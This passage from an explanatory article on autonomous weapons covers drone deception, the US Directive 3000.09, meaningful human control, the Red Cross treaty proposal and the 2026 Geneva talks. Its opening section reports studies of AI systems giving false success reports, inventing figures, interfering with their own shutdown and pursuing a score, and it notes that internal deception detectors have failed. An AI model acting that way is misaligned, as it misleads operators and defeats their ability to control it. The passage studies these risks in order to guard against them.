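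If the allegations are true, people at the company, not the drone, misled its customers. The drone's original data might even have exposed its flaws. The alleged motive is also much easier to establish than a machine's objective, because investigators can question employees and read their emails. But the consequences for the armed force could be similar, since a commander who wrongly believes a drone can fly itself may send it where a pilot can't control it.

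### How far weapons are from this

Terminal guidance software has no model of its operator, so it can't work out what the operator would believe. Deception is still possible without such a model. The robot hand of 2017 had none, and the squirrel rule that Shim and Arkin programmed for deceiving an enemy needed very little of one. A stronger reason to trust guidance software is that, as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody trains it on operators' reactions to its reports, so a false report brings it no reward.

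A manufacturer could remove this protection by accident. If one learning program flew the mission, wrote the report and was scored on the operator's satisfaction with that report, it could raise its score either by flying better or by writing a more satisfying report, and on the hardest missions the report would be easier to improve.

General-purpose language models already have some of the abilities needed to deceive an operator. They can keep track of a long task and write a plausible account of it, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests a model invented return numbers to support a false claim of success. But these results come from tasks involving files, emails and online shopping, and none of the tests involved a weapon. Palisade's robot dog interfered with its shutdown, but that experiment did not test for false reporting. It is too early to conclude that a drone run by such a model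 would deceive its crew, but a buyer would be unwise to assume that its reports were true.

Examining the software's internal numbers is not yet a reliable way to detect deception. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary training. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that internal features labelled as deception mostly stayed inactive while a model was lying, and that turning such features down did not stop the lies. In a separate test on insider trading, other patterns in a model's internal numbers distinguished responses in which it went along with a trade from those in which it refused, so the approach may still improve.

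Comparing the report with an independent record works better, and is how Smyth and colleagues found the false claims. In the example of the twelve houses, a recorder that the drone's software can't alter could log the drone's position and where its camera pointed. The log would show that the camera never pointed at three of the houses, whether the software had lied or made a mistake, but someone would have to read it before the artillery fired.

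## What counts as enough human control?

A log that exposes a drone's false report gives people control only if someone has time to read it and authority to act on it. States, armed forces and researchers disagree about how much control is enough, partly because they disagree about what kind of thing an armed robot is.

### Tool, teammate or agent

Military lawyers and weapons engineers mostly describe a robot as a tool. The commander who chooses to use it answers for the result, and engineers look for a fault if it does something odd. This description assumes that the robot will behave in battle much as it did in tests. The experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva took the same view in 2019, when they adopted 11 guiding principles. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) summarises these principles as requiring people to remain responsible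 for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Researchers who study how people work with machines often call the robot a teammate, and their main concern is trust. In a widely cited 2004 paper, John Lee and Katrina See argued that people should trust automation as far as its abilities justify, and no further. That assumes people can find out how reliable it is. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and each operator receives 20 a week, about 61 per cent of operators will not have seen a mistake after 25 weeks, and they could easily conclude that the machine doesn't make any. Patriot crews before 2003 had a similar problem.

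AI safety researchers tend to describe learning software as an agent that pursues an objective. On this view, reliability is not enough, because an agent may be very good at pursuing the wrong objective, as the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story was at collecting points. An agent therefore needs limits that hold whatever its objective is, such as a firing lock in a separate circuit.

Official documents now mix these vocabularies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, a standard that suits a tool. It also calls for AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue the objectives they set, which would make little sense for a simple tool such as a rifle. According to Just Security, the American company Scale AI combines two of the descriptions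 in its idea of "agentic warfare", in which software agents plan and carry out several steps and work with people as teammates.

"Tool" is still the best description of most weapons in service. The term becomes less useful as software takes on longer tasks, because a commander may know what the software is for without knowing how it will carry out the task.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

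The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Weapons must let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate", which the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, has criticised. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a Phalanx crew with seven seconds to stop a missile has far less time to deliberate than a drone crew that has watched a house for a day.

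The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human "in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. Yet in 2026, NDTV reported, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that is true, this is a practice the department could change without revising the directive.

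The directive's more concrete parts require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Trained operators must also be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.

Testers have to try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they check that the safety features still work. Before the weapon enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testing has limits, and the directive requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels". A senior official oversees the setting of minimum standards.

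Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. If later changes to the algorithms, targets or intended environment take the weapon outside its original approval, it goes through both reviews again.

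Some weapons skip this senior review, though they still have to meet the standard of human judgment and pass tests:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
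- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx falls under the second exemption when it protects a crewed warship from missiles. The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed robots. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Waivers can make sense, because an army whose drones are all being jammed can't wait a year for approval. But urgent need is most likely in a war, when a badly tested weapon would also do the most harm. Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit the waivers and make its reviews transparent.

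### What changed in Washington in 2026

The Pentagon's priorities changed in 2026, but the text of the directive apparently did not. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up military AI. In it he tells the department to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to AI and foresees agentic programs for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The stated aim is an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an article from the Arizona public radio station KJZZ.

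Neither account reports that the memo amended Directive 3000.09. In a June memorandum, President Trump then told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, which implies that it was still in force. That deadline passed by the end of September, but no revised version appears to have been public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text, as it withheld the unclassified targeting doctrine it revised in April. That doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but, according to NDTV, does not provide them.

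The June memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a weapon mid-battle because of a company's decision, but it also removes one outside check on how the armed forces use the software. The issue had come up in the February dispute with Anthropic. Hiebert writes that the company had refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could ensure that they would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake.

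The Government Accountability Office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

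Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. The guidelines are only a memo. But Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before any weapon passes its second senior review, so uncertainty about monitoring would be a serious problem for an autonomous weapon.

Congress may give part of the directive the force of law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This would make the requirement harder for a defence secretary to change, but its central phrase would be as vague as before.

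### Meaningful human control

Many other states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website on the military profession, 42 states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain's military uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

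The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only, such as when an operator approves every target within two seconds of seeing it. "Appropriate" sets no such minimum, because someone could argue that the appropriate amount of human judgment in a very fast battle is almost none.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" its best-known theoretical basis in 2018. They set two conditions for it, neither of which depends on whether a person fires the weapon.

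One proposed condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the crew and its procedures as well as the machine. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a bridge but would not want it to attack while refugees are crossing. Whether the system meets the condition depends on what would happen if refugees appeared. If the drone would recognise them and turn away, or a soldier watching the bridge could call it off, the system tracks the commander's reason. If the drone has no communication link and cannot recognise refugees, the system fails the condition, however carefully the commander considered the launch.

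The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose the drone's engineers know that it confuses lorries with tanks in heavy rain, but not where the army will use it. The lieutenant who launches it can see the rain but does not know about the fault. Each has only half of the necessary knowledge, so tracing fails. Something similar happened with Patriot, whose testers knew that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but whose crews were not taught about it.

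Under both conditions, the degree of human control can be independent of how many approvals a person gives. A ship's gun in automatic mode in an empty stretch of sea might meet them, because the crew has good reason to think that anything flying at the ship at high speed is a missile. An operator who approves a long list of targets but cannot check any of them would not meet the conditions.

Critics object that the phrase is too vague to serve as a rule. Just Security calls it as ambiguous as the American standard, and countries that endorse it may have quite different weapons in mind. The two conditions reduce the vagueness, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how many of them a weapon must respond to. For example, a drone that avoids refugees but can't recognise a surrendering soldier responds to one reason for holding fire but not to another.

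Defenders reply that the laws of war already rely on imprecise terms. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty gives a number for either. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that some imprecision is useful when many states have to accept a standard for new technology, and that existing humanitarian law can supply the standard's minimum meaning.

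This is a fair reply to the complaint that a vague term can't be law, but it is less convincing as a prediction of how states would behave. Armies can interpret "feasible" using manuals, court judgments and decades of practice, and they have very little of that for "meaningful human control". Until they have more, each state would largely be judging its own weapons.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Its 2021 position paper describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

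The rule on targeting people depends on what the weapon is set to attack, so a munition that recognises tanks would not fall under this ban, even though it could kill their crews. One reason for the distinction is the Red Cross's ethical objection to leaving decisions about life and death to machines. Another, practical reason is that a person's status can change more easily than a tank's. A soldier can become a protected person within a second by raising both hands, and software would have to notice.

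The Red Cross cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. States agreed to it before the weapons were widespread, which shows that preventive bans are possible. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that armies could do without, and several armed forces expect autonomy to be central to how they fight.

### The case against binding rules

According to Anews, states that oppose new binding rules argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. That law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States added that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate, and that a broad ban might give up that benefit. The June 2026 memorandum makes a similar claim for military AI in general.

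The memorandum says that America's competitors are developing autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and the April doctrine mentions adversaries' advances as a reason American forces may need full autonomy. According to Hiebert, a Russian diplomat acknowledged at the United Nations in 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

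Many countries are reluctant to sign even non-binding declarations. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI signed its declaration, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that declined.

The argument from existing law is partly right, because a massacre by drone is already a crime. But the dispute is over how much a commander has to know about which targets a weapon will select, and the law leaves that open. There are hardly any fair comparisons between soldiers and machines to show whether autonomy reduces civilian deaths. The argument from rivalry is harder to answer, because a state that kept to a treaty would find it difficult to check whether its enemy was doing the same. The difference between an autonomous drone and a semi-autonomous one may be a software setting.

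### From September to November in Geneva

The expert group reached consensus on a text in early September 2026, after three years of work. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the result as "elements for an instrument" that could serve as the basis for a treaty. The experts did not settle whether such an instrument would be binding.

The group reached agreement only after late changes. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia pushed for these changes, which affected a section on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Van Rooijen had wanted a stronger text from the start, but Austria's delegation made a similar complaint. Because the group works by consensus, any state willing to block the whole text could demand changes.

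In October, 163 states in a United Nations General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots then asked the November conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

The conference opened on 16 November and ran through the night into 21 November. Its members gave the experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, which could still be a binding protocol.

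The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and obstructed tighter limits, and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, although it depends on armed drones more than almost any other country.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" even though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than a decade of discussion, states have agreed to write a document, but they could spend two years on one that is not binding.

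Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the Geneva convention, after progress there had stalled. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could have clearer rules and arrive sooner, but probably wouldn't bind the states with the most advanced weapons.

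### Three weapons under three standards

The table applies the American directive, the two philosophical conditions and the Red Cross proposal to a remotely operated machine-gun UGV, the Harpy, and a drone that, like the one in the Swedish test, ranks its own targets. It treats each weapon as if it belonged to an army that had adopted the standard being applied.

| Weapon | US directive | Meaningful human control | Red Cross proposal |
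|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated machine-gun UGV | Acceptable with trained operators and adequate tests; no senior review | Probably satisfied while the link and the picture are good | Not an autonomous weapon, so the new rules would not apply |
| Harpy | Autonomous; needs both senior reviews | Tracing probably satisfied; tracking depends on where and for how long the crew uses it | Probably allowed, with limits on targets, area and time |
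| Drone that ranks its own targets | Autonomous if it may strike unaided; needs both senior reviews | Doubtful on tracking and tracing | Banned if unpredictable or set to attack people; otherwise restricted |

The UGV passes most easily, although it is the only one of the three used mainly against people. Its operator can stop shooting if the camera shows somebody surrendering. A bad picture or a tired operator would weaken this control without changing the robot's classification under the directive or the Red Cross proposal.

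The Harpy is an unsupervised offensive weapon, so none of the directive's exemptions applies. Its simple rules make tracing easier, since an officer can learn exactly which signals it will attack. Tracking is harder because the Harpy responds to a radar signal but not to a school next to the radar, so its crew has to account for the school beforehand by choosing another area or a shorter flight. The Harpy might therefore be under meaningful human control over a desert but not over a port.

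The ranking drone's ability to strike on its own, rather than its ranking, triggers the American senior review. An army could avoid this review by fielding the drone without any mode that lets it strike alone. If the army kept that mode, the reviewing officials would need evidence from far more than one successful flight over snow.

Whether the drone meets the other two standards also depends on evidence its makers have not published. It picked out an armoured engineering vehicle, which suggests it responds to military value. Nobody outside the project knows whether it would still attack if an ambulance were parked beside the vehicle, or whether any officer could explain why it ranks one object above another. A manufacturer that could answer both questions would have a much better case for restricting the weapon instead of banning it.

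A change of settings could also reverse the UGV's result, and an inspection of its gun, tracks and camera would not reveal the change. If its crew programmed it to fire at any human figure in front of it whenever the link failed, it would be an autonomous weapon and need both senior reviews. It could not respond to a surrender, and the Red Cross proposal would ban it for targeting people.
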